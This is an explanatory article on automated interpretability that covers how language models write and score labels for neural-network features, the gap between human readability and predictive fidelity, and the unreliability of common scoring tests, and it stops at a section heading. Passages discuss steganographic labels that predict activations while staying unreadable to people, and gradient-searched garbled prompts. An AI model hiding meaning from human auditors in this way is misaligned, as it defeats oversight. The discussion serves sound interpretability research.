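# Feature labels that people can read and that predict model activations

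## What is a feature label, and what do naturalness and fidelity mean?

A feature label is a short text about one internal part of a neural network. It describes what the input must contain for that part to become active, such as "legal language" or "Hebrew text". Automated interpretability is the field of AI research that uses language models to write such labels, because large networks have far more parts than people could inspect by hand. In 2023 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published machine-written labels for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2, one of its early language models. A good label needs both naturalness, which means that a person can understand it, and fidelity, which means that someone who knows only the label can predict when the part is active. A text can have either property without the other.

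### Activations, neurons and features

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer it computes a long list of numbers for the token, called the activation. A neuron is one unit inside a layer, and it is active on a token when its value for that token is above zero.

Individual neurons are hard to label because many of them respond to several unrelated things. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* gives the example of a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and an accurate label for it has to list all of these things. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*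 (2023) discusses one possible cause, which is that models may learn more distinct features than a layer has dimensions, so several features have to share the same neurons.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) gives researchers better units to label. It is a separate network that they train to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

h ≈ b + z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … + zₘwₘ

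Here h is the activation, b is a constant, each w is a fixed direction, and each z measures how strongly that direction is present. The dictionary has many more entries than h has numbers, but almost all the z values are zero on any one token. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) used autoencoders in which fewer than 60 were non-zero at a time. Each z is a feature, but the word also covers neurons and any other unit or direction whose value researchers can track across many inputs. Anthropic split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, with separate ones for DNA sequences and nutrition statements. A human evaluator who did not know which were features and which were neurons rated the features as much easier to interpret.

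Somebody has to label these features after training. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that training rewards an SAE only for rebuilding the activation from a few directions, and that the SAE would score just as well if nobody could understand those directions.

### How a feature gets its label

Much of the field follows the procedure that Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used to produce OpenAI's GPT-2 labels in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. The course notes *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describe it step by step. The researchers ran GPT-2 on 50,000 texts and kept the 20 that activated each neuron most. They showed these texts, with the neuron's value on each token, to an explainer, the much larger model GPT-4, and asked it for a short description of what the neuron responds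 to. A second copy of GPT-4 acted as the reader, which is called a simulator when it works token by token. It received the label and some evaluation texts without the true values, and predicted the neuron's value on every token. The researchers then compared the predicted values with the real ones.

Paulo and colleagues scaled this up to SAE features. They recorded activations over 10 million tokens of text and showed the explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, 40 excerpts per feature, each 32 tokens long, with the active tokens marked. One resulting label begins "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change". The excerpts for that feature mention people who "were forced to retreat", someone who wants to circle back, and the term "regression".

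A label depends heavily on which excerpts the explainer sees. When Paulo and colleagues showed it only the excerpts that activated the feature most strongly, the labels were concise and specific but didn't cover inputs that activated the feature weakly. Excerpts from across the whole range gave labels with wider coverage, but some were too broad to mean much. So the excerpts that produce the clearest label may not produce the most predictive one.

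*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to write labels without any examples. They insert a feature's direction w into a language model trained to describe such directions in words. They object that the usual pipeline captures what the excerpts have in common, which may differ from what the feature represents. With the most training data, their largest model agreed with an existing reference label for 52% of the features in a general test set. That number is hard to interpret because the reference labels themselves came from top excerpts, and two labels can agree but both predict badly. Meng and colleagues accept that agreement with the reference labels does not establish that a label is correct.

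### Naturalness

Naturalness is the degree to which a text is fluent, short and coherent and uses words in their ordinary sense, so that a person understands it as intended. Keeping these parts separate helps because a label can fail on just one of them.

Fluency is the simplest property, since a label is fluent if it reads as a phrase or sentence rather than a string of fragments. Length is more complicated. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, treat conciseness as a virtue separate from accuracy and measure it as the number of bits an explanation takes up given what the audience already knows. "Byzantine Empire" is a very short label for a feature that is active on Constantinople, on the Eastern Roman Empire and on the same subject in French and Spanish, but it works only because the reader already knows the history. A label can also be too short. *Semantic Regexes*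 (2025) proposed a compact notation for labels and tested it on 24 AI experts. For two of the twelve features, the compact labels were accurate but gave too little detail for participants to come up with inputs that strongly activated the feature.

Coherence means that the parts of a text belong to one idea. "Academic citations, HTTP requests and Korean text" is fluent and short but incoherent, because it accurately describes a neuron that responds to unrelated things. *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (2024) uses this link between label and neuron to estimate how readable a concept is from how similar in meaning the inputs that activate it most are. It acknowledges that the estimate may miss other things that a readable explanation needs. One of these is surely wording, which the estimate doesn't measure.

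Whether words keep their ordinary meanings is probably the hardest part to check, because a sentence can look normal even when one of its words has come to mean something else.

### Fidelity

Fidelity is how well a reader can predict a feature's activations from its label alone. It depends on the reader, since the same label might let GPT-4 predict the activations almost perfectly while a person could only guess.

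When the reader is a person, naturalness and fidelity are nearly the same demand, because people cannot predict much from a text they do not understand. *Semantic Regexes* defines an accurate mental model of a feature as the ability to state what does and does not activate it. The two demands can conflict when the reader is a model, which is the normal case because paying people to predict millions of values would cost too much. Atkinson and Feucht mention the worry that a label might predict a neuron's behaviour in ways no person could interpret, which they call steganography, the hiding of messages in innocent-looking text. Bills and colleagues checked for this and found that people did prefer the labels that scored well. This is reassuring about their labels as a group, but it cannot rule out exceptions, and their explainer was writing its usual prose, with no training to improve the simulator's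 predictions.

### One feature, four labels

For example, suppose a feature is active only on the token "54", and is active wherever that token occurs, as in "54 years old", "Highway 54" or "lost 54–48".

| Label | Can a person understand it? | Can a reader predict the feature from it? |
|---|---|---|
| "The number 54, written in digits" | Yes | Yes |
| "People's ages" | Yes | Badly |
| "xenon nightclub digits" | No | Yes, with the right associations |
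| "ledger gas mostly Tuesday" | No | No |

A real pipeline could mistakenly produce the label "People's ages" if the excerpts with the strongest activations happened to come from obituaries, because the label would fit every one of them. A reader who relies on this label will wrongly expect the feature to be active on "aged 37" and inactive on "Highway 54".

The label "Xenon nightclub digits" suggests the number 54 by association, because xenon has atomic number 54 and Studio 54 was a famous New York nightclub. A model that knows both facts could infer the number and predict the feature well, but most people would think of neon signs.

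Even the good label has to be worded carefully. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) observe in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* that ordinary phrases refer to things in the world, while a language model processes only strings. For example, they take "years between 2000 and 2003" to cover the string "the year before 2002" as well. If the good label left out "written in digits", a careful reader would expect the feature to be active on "fifty-four" too.

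### What fidelity leaves out

A label with high fidelity lets people predict when a feature is active, but not necessarily how the feature affects the model's output. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. The neuron might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might count sentences, and its label would be the same in both cases. *Beyond Top Activations* (2026) calls descriptions of when a feature is active input-based, and descriptions of its effect on the output output-based. Some features are easy to describe only by their output. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes a model produce words related to reputation but has no simple input-based description.

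Huang and colleagues tested whether neurons have the causal effects that their labels imply. For example, one can take the prompt "The year after 2023 is" and replace a neuron's value with the one it has when the prompt mentions 2000 instead. If the neuron carries the year, the model should answer 2001. They ran swaps of this kind on groups of neurons chosen by their GPT-4 labels, and on most tasks the effect was about the same as for neurons chosen at random. This suggests that the labels are a poor guide for editing a model. I wouldn't attribute the whole result to the labels, however, because the experimenters found no task on which changing a single neuron changed the model's behaviour.

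Good prediction also doesn't prove that a label names the right property. Šekrst and Geld note that the test can't distinguish a label for what a feature responds to from a label for something correlated with it. In a corpus of obituaries, for example, the label "people's ages" would seem much more accurate than it is.

Plausibility is a separate property, defined as how convincing an explanation is to people. In the standard reference, *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insist on separating it from faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning. They worry about a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but false explanation. They also imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. People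 would make better decisions with this system because the highlighted punctuation would lead them to distrust the wrong predictions, even though every explanation would be false. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not include human judgments of an explanation's quality.

Fidelity is a weaker property than faithfulness in their sense, since a label can predict a feature's activations without describing how the network computes the feature. Plausibility and naturalness are also easy to confuse. "Words for the moon" is a natural label for the "54" feature, but nobody who had seen the excerpts would believe it. A person can judge naturalness from the label's text alone. Plausibility depends on what that person already believes about the feature, and fidelity depends on the feature's activations.

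### Labels and explanations of single activations

Some of the most direct evidence on how naturalness and fidelity conflict comes from descriptions of whole activations rather than labels for single features. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Each description concerns one moment of processing. For example, the baseline system in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) takes as input the activation at a single token position, from layer 24 of the language model Qwen3-8B.

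In the sentence "She turned 54 on Friday", the "54" feature has the same label as it does everywhere else. An explanation of the activation at the token "54" has to cover more, because the activation probably also reflects the birthday, the woman and the words likely to come next. A text that leaves these out will reconstruct the activation poorly.

Results about activation explanations therefore apply only partly to labels. The basic risk is the same: Fraser-Taliente and colleagues state that nothing in their training objective requires the text to be readable, and neither does anything in the objective for a label selected or trained purely for a reader's predictions. But the size of the problem may differ. An activation explanation can do well by retelling the passage that the model has just processed, whereas a label has no single passage to retell and must hold on inputs that the explainer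 never saw. The optimization pressure also differs, because the usual labelling pipeline asks an ordinary model for an ordinary sentence, while systems that explain activations adjust the writer over many rounds to suit the reconstructor.

### Who needs both properties

The clearest case is auditors, who examine a model for bias or dangerous behaviour, often without knowing in advance what they are looking for. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that SAEs are most useful for this kind of work. Simpler methods often beat SAEs at detecting a concept that the researcher can already name, but an SAE with labels can reveal concepts that nobody thought to ask about, such as an unsuspected topic that biases a model's outputs. An auditor will recognise such a concept only if its label makes sense, and will waste time on it or clear a faulty model if the label is wrong.

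Programs that search through labels also need both naturalness and fidelity. They can handle clumsy prose, but the words must have their ordinary meanings. When an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 kept answering English prompts in Russian and other languages, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues searched explanations of its activations for the names of languages, and found the target language well before the model switched to it. The search worked because the explanations used "Russian" in its ordinary sense. If the describing model had drifted into using a private word for it, the search would have found nothing, even if the reconstructor had still rebuilt the activations as well as before.

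## How is it tested whether a label predicts activations?

Researchers test a label by giving it to a reader, usually a language model, and comparing the reader's predictions with the feature's real activations. The tests differ in what the reader predicts and which texts the researchers use. These choices matter because a label that is far too broad can get a perfect score on one test and fail another.

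### The simulation score

Most later tests build on the simulation score, which Bills and colleagues introduced in 2023, or try to correct it. The simulator predicts the feature's value on every token from the label alone, and the score is the Pearson correlation between these predictions and the true values:

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(pᵢ − p̄) / √( Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(pᵢ − p̄)² )

Here aᵢ is the true value on token i, pᵢ is the predicted value, and ā and p̄ are their averages across tokens. A score of 1 means the predicted and true values have a perfect increasing linear relationship, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

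Suppose a feature's true activations on five tokens are (0, 0, 8, 0, 2). A reader with a narrow label predicts (0, 0, 10, 0, 0), and the correlation between the predicted and true values is 60/√(48 × 80), or 0.97. A reader with a broad label also expects the feature to be active on the second token and predicts (0, 10, 10, 0, 0), which lowers the correlation to 40/√(48 × 120), or 0.53.

Missing the weak activation on the last token barely lowers the narrow label's score, because large values dominate the correlation. The scale of the predictions doesn't matter, since predicting 5 instead of 10 on the third token would also give 0.97. So a high simulation score mainly means the reader can find the strong activations.

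Bills and colleagues also used a more demanding test, ablation scoring, which Atkinson and Feucht describe. While GPT-2 was running, they replaced a neuron's real values with the simulator's predictions and measured how much the model's output changed. They then compared this with the change from using the neuron's average value instead. The score is 1 if using the predictions leaves the output the same, and 0 if it changes the output as much as using the average does. This test took a lot of compute, so they mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

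In the first results, Bills and colleagues found over 1,000 neurons whose labels scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority of labels scored badly. They raised the average score in one layer from 0.147 to 0.718 by changing the feature instead of the label. To do this, they alternated between writing a label for a direction in the layer and adjusting the direction to fit the simulator's predictions. A low score can therefore be due to the feature, since a polysemantic neuron may have no short and accurate label.

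### Why simulation favours broad labels

Most features are inactive on almost every token, so a handful of random texts may contain no activations. Bills and colleagues therefore also reported scores on a "top-and-random" mixture, which Huang and colleagues describe as five texts with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. According to Paulo and colleagues, this reduces noise with little computation but introduces bias. The mixture makes labels look better than they are. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* reports significantly lower scores on random texts alone, although SAE features still scored higher than the alternatives.

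EleutherAI, the research group behind Paulo's paper, points out that simulation is biased towards recall. Recall is the share of a feature's activations that a label covers, and precision is the share of the label's positive predictions that are correct. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that is active on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad, with perfect recall but low precision. The label "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow, with perfect precision but lower recall. The bias arises because a simulator could mark every "stop" as active and still get a high correlation.

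The bias towards broad labels comes from the test texts, which contain too few cases where a broad label is wrong, rather than from the correlation formula. Suppose the five top texts contain "don't stop" three times and "won't stop" twice, the five random texts don't contain "stop" at all, and the feature is either on or off. The broad label then scores 1.0 and the narrow one about 0.77. But suppose only one in ten occurrences of "stop" in ordinary text follows "don't" or "won't". For a rare on-off feature, the correlation is roughly √(precision × recall). On a large sample of ordinary text, the broad label would therefore score only 0.32, while the narrow one would stay near 0.77.

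OpenAI's researchers knew from the start that the explanations were overly broad. According to the contribution notes of Bills and colleagues, Leo Gao was the first to notice this and also discovered a "don't stop" neuron.

### Detection and fuzzing

In 2024 Paulo and colleagues replaced predicting activation values with answering a yes-or-no question. They argue that SAE features are zero so often that most of their variation comes from whether they are active at all. In their detection test, the reader gets the label and five excerpts and decides which of them activate the feature. For a label about the tight end position in American football, the reader should pick the sentence about the Patriots' tight end Rob Gronkowski and reject one about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*. In EleutherAI's version, each feature had 50 active excerpts, spread evenly from the weakest activations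 to the strongest, and 20 random inactive ones. Weak activations therefore count as much as strong ones, unlike in simulation.

A label can do well on detection without identifying which tokens activate the feature. The label "sports news" might do well on the tight end feature simply because the feature's active excerpts come from sports news. Fuzzing tests for this by marking tokens inside excerpts that all activate the feature. The marks are on the active tokens in some excerpts and on random tokens in others. The reader has to tell which excerpts are marked correctly, and the label "sports news" would be little help in doing so.

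Both tests are much cheaper than simulation. At July 2024 prices, EleutherAI estimated that scoring a million features with GPT-4o mini would cost about $125 by detection or fuzzing and $4,700 by simulation. The average of the detection and fuzzing scores had a correlation of 0.61 with the simulation score, which is decent agreement, but many features must still have ranked quite differently.

Neither test solves the problem with broad labels. A random inactive excerpt rarely contains "stop", and a random mark in an active excerpt rarely lands on a second "stop", so the label "the word 'stop'" still scores almost perfectly. EleutherAI acknowledges that its tests share simulation's bias towards recall, and expects the problem to get worse as SAEs grow and their features become more specific. It also found that readers recognised almost none of the wrongly marked excerpts in fuzzing, even though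 the wrong marks were on random tokens and should have been easy to spot.

Researchers still rely on this kind of test. *Sparse Transformer* (October 2026) uses it to show that a language model with sparsely active neurons is easier to interpret. GPT-4o mini labelled 100 random neurons, then used each label to sort 20 new excerpts into those that activated the neuron and those that didn't, with ten of each. It was right 86.6% of the time for the sparse model and 56.5% for a small dense one, where guessing would give 50%. The gap is large, but the only counterexamples were excerpts that left the neuron silent, so the test can't measure how many of the sparse model's labels are too broad.

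### Generation, clarity and purity

In generation scoring, a language model reads the label and writes texts that should activate the feature, and the researchers check whether they do. Suppose a feature activates on "stop" in "don't stop" and "won't stop", but not in "The bus came to a stop". The label "the word 'stop'" scores badly because the model may write sentences like the one about the bus. The label "'stop' after 'don't'" scores perfectly even though it misses "won't stop", since all the sentences the model writes from it activate the feature. EleutherAI tried this on 300 labels and found that a significant fraction didn't lead to any activating sentences. Some of these labels probably left out necessary context, but the model that wrote the sentences may also have been too weak.

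Since each test misses something, Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, propose using several at once. Their clarity score is a form of generation scoring:

clarity = |2P − 1|

Clarity measures how likely a text written from the label is to activate the feature more strongly than a random natural text. It is 1 if this always happens and 0 if it happens half the time. Puri and colleagues give the example of a feature for the expression "under someone's belt" with the label "belt". Texts about belts don't activate the feature strongly, so the label has low clarity, but it does well on their other tests because the natural texts that activate the feature do contain the word "belt".

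Purity uses natural texts. A language model rates whether the labelled concept is absent from each text, partly present or clearly present, and the researchers discard the middle group. They rank the remaining texts by how strongly they activate the feature and calculate the average precision:

AP = Σ (rⱼ − rⱼ₋₁) × pⱼ

The sum is over the texts in ranked order, where rⱼ and pⱼ are the recall and precision when the cut-off is at text j. Precision and recall are swapped here because the feature's activation is now the prediction and the rating is the truth. Purity falls if texts without the labelled concept also activate the feature strongly.

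For example, a sample might have ten texts, five of which activate the "stop" feature. From strongest to weakest activation, these five contain "don't stop", "won't stop", "don't stop", "won't stop" and "don't stop". A sixth text contains "stop" but doesn't activate the feature, and the other four are unrelated. The narrow label has a purity of 0.76, because "won't stop" texts rank above some of the "don't stop" texts. The broad label has a purity of 0.93, slightly below 1 because of the sixth text. Its purity would be much lower if the sample had many inactive texts containing "stop".

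| Test | Does "the word 'stop'" lose points for being too broad? | Does "'stop' after 'don't'" lose points for being too narrow? |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Only if the texts contain inactive uses of "stop" | Yes |
| Detection | Only if the texts contain inactive uses of "stop" | Yes |
| Fuzzing | Rarely | Yes |
| Generation and clarity | Yes | No |
| Purity | Only if the texts contain inactive uses of "stop" | Yes |

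A neuron can have low purity even when its label has a good simulation score. Puri and colleagues examined labels for neurons of Llama 3.1 8B that another team had generated with an explainer fine-tuned on the labels with the best simulation scores. Many of the neurons had low purity. The 10% of neurons with the highest simulation scores had only slightly better clarity than average, and their purity was worse than average. Puri and colleagues attribute the labels' weaknesses to the fine-tuning, which rewarded only high simulation scores.

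Their comparison of neurons with SAE features also shows why one score isn't enough. In the language model Gemma 2 2B, SAE features had higher purity than neurons (0.69 against 0.61) but lower clarity (0.57 against 0.67). The SAE features responded to fewer unrelated things, but the explainer's descriptions of what they responded to were less precise. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem. A feature may be active only on a very specific pattern, which the explainer either misses or describes too vaguely to be useful. The paper gives "variety of words on variety of topics" as a typical result.

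### A stricter test of the GPT-2 labels

In 2023, Huang and colleagues looked directly for mistakes in OpenAI's highest-scoring GPT-2 labels. They sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 labels with simulation scores of at least 0.8. They read each label as a claim that the neuron is active on a string if and only if the string fits the label, and built two sets of sentences for each one.

For the first set, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the label and put each into a sentence. If the neuron was inactive on the phrase, the label's prediction was wrong. For the second set, the researchers searched a large corpus for strings that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether they fit the label. If they didn't, the label was incomplete. The label "days of the week" failed both tests, because its neuron was inactive on "Thursday" in a sentence about grocery shopping and active in a sentence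 about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

The labels tested, which were about the best 0.6% of all the labels, had an average precision of 0.64 and an average recall of 0.50. This means the neurons were inactive on about a third of the phrases that should have activated them, and half of the strings that did activate them didn't fit the label. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.56, compared with zero for labels paired with random neurons.

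Huang and colleagues give an example of how a bad label can get a high simulation score. A neuron is active only on "2000", but its label is "year 2000 and 2001". Half of what the label covers is wrong, but this error lowers the simulation score only if at least one of the five random texts contains "2001". If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five does is about 0.5%.

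The F1 scores had a correlation of −0.1 with the simulation scores. This is limited evidence against simulation scores, because the sample contained only labels that scored between 0.8 and 1, and correlations tend to be weak within such a narrow range. The test also counts any value above zero as active, while OpenAI claimed only that the best labels accounted for most of a neuron's strongest activations. Some of the missed strings may be weak activations that the labels were not meant to cover. The low precision is a more serious problem, since a neuron labelled "days of the week" should respond to "Thursday".

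A strict test also requires deciding what the label means. One label reads "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", and it is unclear whether a question mark fits. More than 30% of OpenAI's labels contain the phrase "related to", so the reader has to judge how close a relation counts. Huang and colleagues removed ambiguous sentences from their test sets, so if anything their error rates understate the confusion a real user would face.

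In their second test, the causal one, Huang and colleagues swapped neuron values between prompts in tasks such as converting miles to kilometres, putting verbs into the past tense and naming capital cities. Choosing neurons by their labels worked better than choosing at random only for neurons related to numbers. Choosing them by how closely their activations tracked the relevant tokens worked far better, and in the first layer the top 20% of neurons chosen this way accounted for 80% of the causal effect. So neurons with the right effects did exist, at least in groups of several hundred, but they could not be found from the labels.

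Puri and colleagues' causal measure gives a broadly similar result. They strengthen, weaken or reverse a feature's value while the model writes, then measure how much more often the labelled concept appears, as a share of the largest possible increase. For Gemma 2 2B, the average was about 0.01 for neurons and 0.17 for SAE features. They call this measure faithfulness, though it is much narrower than faithfulness as Jacovi and Goldberg define it. The measure also doesn't work well for features that suppress a concept.

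### How reliable are the scores?

All these tests involve arbitrary choices, such as which texts to use and which model writes the labels. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how much these choices affect the results. In this study from July 2026 they scored about 250 SAE features in each experiment, from the small language model Pythia-160M and the larger Apertus-8B, while changing one part of the procedure at a time. Their measure of reliability is the intraclass correlation:

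ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

The variance within features is how much a feature's score changes between runs. An ICC near 1 means features keep their scores across runs, and an ICC near 0 means a feature's score depends almost entirely on the run. Values below 0.5 count as poor. The first number in each cell is for Pythia and the second is for Apertus.

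| What changed between runs | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the texts | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Random draw of active excerpts | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

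The second row is the most damaging. A feature's score shouldn't depend on which excerpts were drawn, but simulation and purity scores depend almost entirely on that. For these scores and for detection, the ten highest-scoring features in one draw overlapped with the ten highest in another about as much as chance would predict. Scores also changed with the source of the texts, which is harder to interpret because a feature for computer code might really be easier to predict on GitHub than on Wikipedia. But that doesn't explain why scores changed between two collections of general web text.

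Averages over many features are steadier. On Pythia, the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four sources of text, even though the scores of individual features rose and fell. An average can therefore be informative, but researchers who select single features for a high score in one run are probably selecting ones that scored high by chance. Chance variation might also have contributed to the weak correlation that Huang and colleagues found, since each of their simulation scores came from only ten texts.

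Comparisons between types of SAE are doubtful for the same reason. The random draw accounted for 59% of the variation in simulation scores on Pythia, and the type of SAE for less than 7%. If two papers use different procedures and report slightly different scores for their SAEs, the difference may have nothing to do with the SAEs. Van der Ben and colleagues say they studied only whether the scores are consistent, and a consistent score could still measure the wrong thing.

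### High scores for untrained networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested what a high score implies about the network. They took Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the learned weights with random numbers, so the models could no longer do anything useful with language. They trained SAEs on both the normal and the random versions, had Llama 3.1 70B label 100 features from each SAE, and scored the labels mainly by fuzzing.

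In the larger models, the random networks' features scored about as well as the trained networks' features, while the gap was wider in the smallest models. The test could still detect a complete lack of structure, because scores were close to chance in a control where every token got a new random representation each time it appeared. Van der Ben and colleagues found fuzzing unreliable for scoring single features, but the comparison between random and trained networks uses averages, and detection gave similar curves.

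The random networks' features probably scored well because they were very simple. Many responded to only one or a few tokens, and a random network can easily have such a feature because the same token always enters it as the same numbers. A feature for the token "54" is easy to label and predict whether or not the network has learned anything about numbers. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, which suggests more abstract content, but this didn't raise their scores. High scores do show that a reader can predict the features from their labels, but they are misleading if taken as evidence that the features reflect something the network has learned. Heap and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely report scores for a random network alongside those for the trained one.

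### Readability is missing from the formulas

The simulation score is calculated only from true and predicted activations, so two labels that lead to the same predictions get the same score. For example, "The number 54, written in digits" and "xenon nightclub digits" would score equally if the simulator could decode both. Detection and fuzzing scores likewise depend only on which answers are right or wrong. Clarity measures whether a language model can write activating texts from a label, even one that a person might find baffling. Puri and colleagues also accept a label that covers several unrelated topics, as long as it describes all of them.

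The last row of the reliability table is consistent with this, since rewording a label hardly changed its simulation or detection score. That is desirable in a test of accuracy, but it also means that clearer wording doesn't raise the score unless it helps the model that reads the label.

Testing whether high-scoring labels are readable requires evidence from people. Bills and colleagues paid contractors to write and evaluate labels, but people were choosing between ordinary English descriptions, so the result mostly shows that they prefer the more accurate of two readable labels. Bills and colleagues also report that GPT-4 wrote worse labels than people did, and according to Atkinson and Feucht, even the best simulators predicted activations less well than people did.

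*Sparse Transformer* justifies its choice of test by citing earlier work in which such scores agreed closely with human assessments. EleutherAI is more cautious. One of its researchers labelled 35 features by hand, and EleutherAI tested his labels in the same way as those written by language models. It comments that people don't always write labels to do well at detection and fuzzing, and that the labels people find good might need a different kind of score.

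## Why can a label predict well when people cannot understand it?

A prediction test measures what a label means to the model that reads it, and that model may take a meaning from the text that no person would. If researchers train the reader together with the explainer, the two models can come to use any word for anything without losing accuracy. Freezing the reader's weights keeps words tied to the meanings it learned from ordinary text, but some of those meanings are associations that people don't share.

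### A trained reader can learn any code

Suppose an explainer E turns some activations x into a text E(x), and a reader R turns the text into a prediction R(E(x)). Training adjusts both models to reduce the average distance between x and R(E(x)). Now take any one-to-one recoding π, which gives every text a replacement and never gives two texts the same one. Its inverse π⁻¹ recovers the original text. The proof that recoding costs nothing takes two steps:

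1. Let the new explainer be E′(x) = π(E(x)) and the new reader be R′(t) = R(π⁻¹(t)). Then R′(E′(x)) = R(π⁻¹(π(E(x)))) = R(E(x)), so every prediction stays the same.
2. The best reader of the recoded texts is therefore at least as accurate as the best reader of the originals. Undoing the recoding gives the same result in the other direction, so the lowest achievable errors are equal.

What the texts mean to a person doesn't come into it, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept about their own training objective.

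For example, suppose four features have good labels, and a recoding passes each label on to a different feature.

| The feature is active on | Original label | Label after recoding |
|---|---|---|
| The token "54" | "The number 54, written in digits" | "Hebrew text" |
| Hebrew | "Hebrew text" | "Legal language" |
| Contracts and statutes | "Legal language" | "Full stops" |
| Full stops | "Full stops" | "The number 54, written in digits" |

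When the labels of four features are reassigned so that none keeps its own, a trained reader learns that "Hebrew text" now means the token "54" and predicts as well as before, but a person who reads the new labels gets all four features wrong. A trained reader does equally well with any of the 24 ways to assign the four labels, but a person gets every feature right with only one of them and every feature wrong with nine. Limiting the length of labels or checking their fluency wouldn't prevent this, because the recoding reuses the same four labels.

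The proof assumes that the reader can learn the inverse, and some codes are much harder to learn than others. If the recoding shuffles whole labels, the reader has to memorise every pair and can't interpret a label it has never seen. A recoding that replaces single words is easier to learn, because a reader that has learned to take "punk" as "child" can apply this to every new label that contains the word.

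The proof also concerns the lowest achievable error and doesn't show that training will produce a code. If the models start with ordinary English, merely exchanging words doesn't improve their predictions, but departing from English to save space may. Words like "the" and "of" help people follow a sentence but add little information about the activations, so a label of limited length may predict better without them.

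### What freezing the reader changes

The usual labelling pipeline uses a frozen reader, such as GPT-4. If the "54" feature is labelled "Hebrew text", the reader will wrongly predict that it activates on Hebrew, so swapping labels arbitrarily lowers the score here.

Freezing doesn't make the score depend on readability, so a label like "xenon nightclub digits" can still do as well as a plain one. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens also allows about 10⁴⁵ texts of ten tokens, and very few of them are readable English. Whether this matters in practice depends on how researchers look for labels. A model asked for one ordinary sentence will rarely produce anything strange, but a search that tries out tokens and keeps whatever improves the predictions can produce almost any string of tokens.

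### Garbled prompts that work

Researchers have run searches of this kind on prompts, the texts that people give a language model to get a response. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, took 100 ordinary prompts and had a frozen model, Vicuna-7B, write 100 responses to each. They then searched for a new prompt that would make those responses as likely as possible. At each step, the search used the model's gradients to find promising replacements for single tokens and kept the best one. They measured how far a new prompt was from the original by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

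D = average over responses d of [log P(d | original prompt) − log P(d | new prompt)]

D is zero when both prompts give every response the same probability. For comparison, Melamed and colleagues showed GPT-4 the same responses and asked it for a prompt that could have produced them.

One of the original prompts was "Name two ways to aerate soil." GPT-4 suggested "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", with a divergence of 19.4. The search found "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno", with a divergence of only 3.7. Part of this string is less random than it looks, since "két" is Hungarian for "two". Vicuna has seen text in many languages, so it can use a word that most English speakers wouldn't recognize.

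The search found a prompt closer to the original than GPT-4's suggestion in 92% of cases when it started from that suggestion, and in 54% when it started from arbitrary tokens. Starting from readable text therefore helped the search find better prompts, but they didn't stay readable.

The original prompt has a divergence of zero by definition, so an excellent readable prompt always existed, but the search failed to find it. These numbers therefore don't mean that garbled prompts are better than the best readable ones. The search could also test its candidates on the model, while GPT-4 had to guess. When Melamed and colleagues added a penalty for text to which the model assigned a low probability, the prompts contained fewer strange tokens and still beat GPT-4's for 81% of the originals, but they lost to the prompts found without the penalty 70% of the time.

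Both the recognisable words and the odd tokens in a garbled prompt affect the model's responses. When Melamed and colleagues replaced single tokens with a marker for an unknown token, the responses generally changed more for garbled prompts than for ordinary ones. Shuffling the tokens changed the responses less for garbled prompts than for ordinary ones in the Pythia models, but more in Mistral.

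The garbled prompts also worked on models that weren't used in the search. GPT-4 rated the responses on a three-point scale, and the prompts found on Vicuna got the top rating 75% of the time with Gemini Pro, 62% with GPT-4 and 36% with Claude 3 Haiku. *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024) cites earlier work in which such prompts transferred even to much larger models. Different models evidently share some associations that people lack. So if a second model can use a strange label, this doesn't show that a person could.

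### How much of the meaning survives

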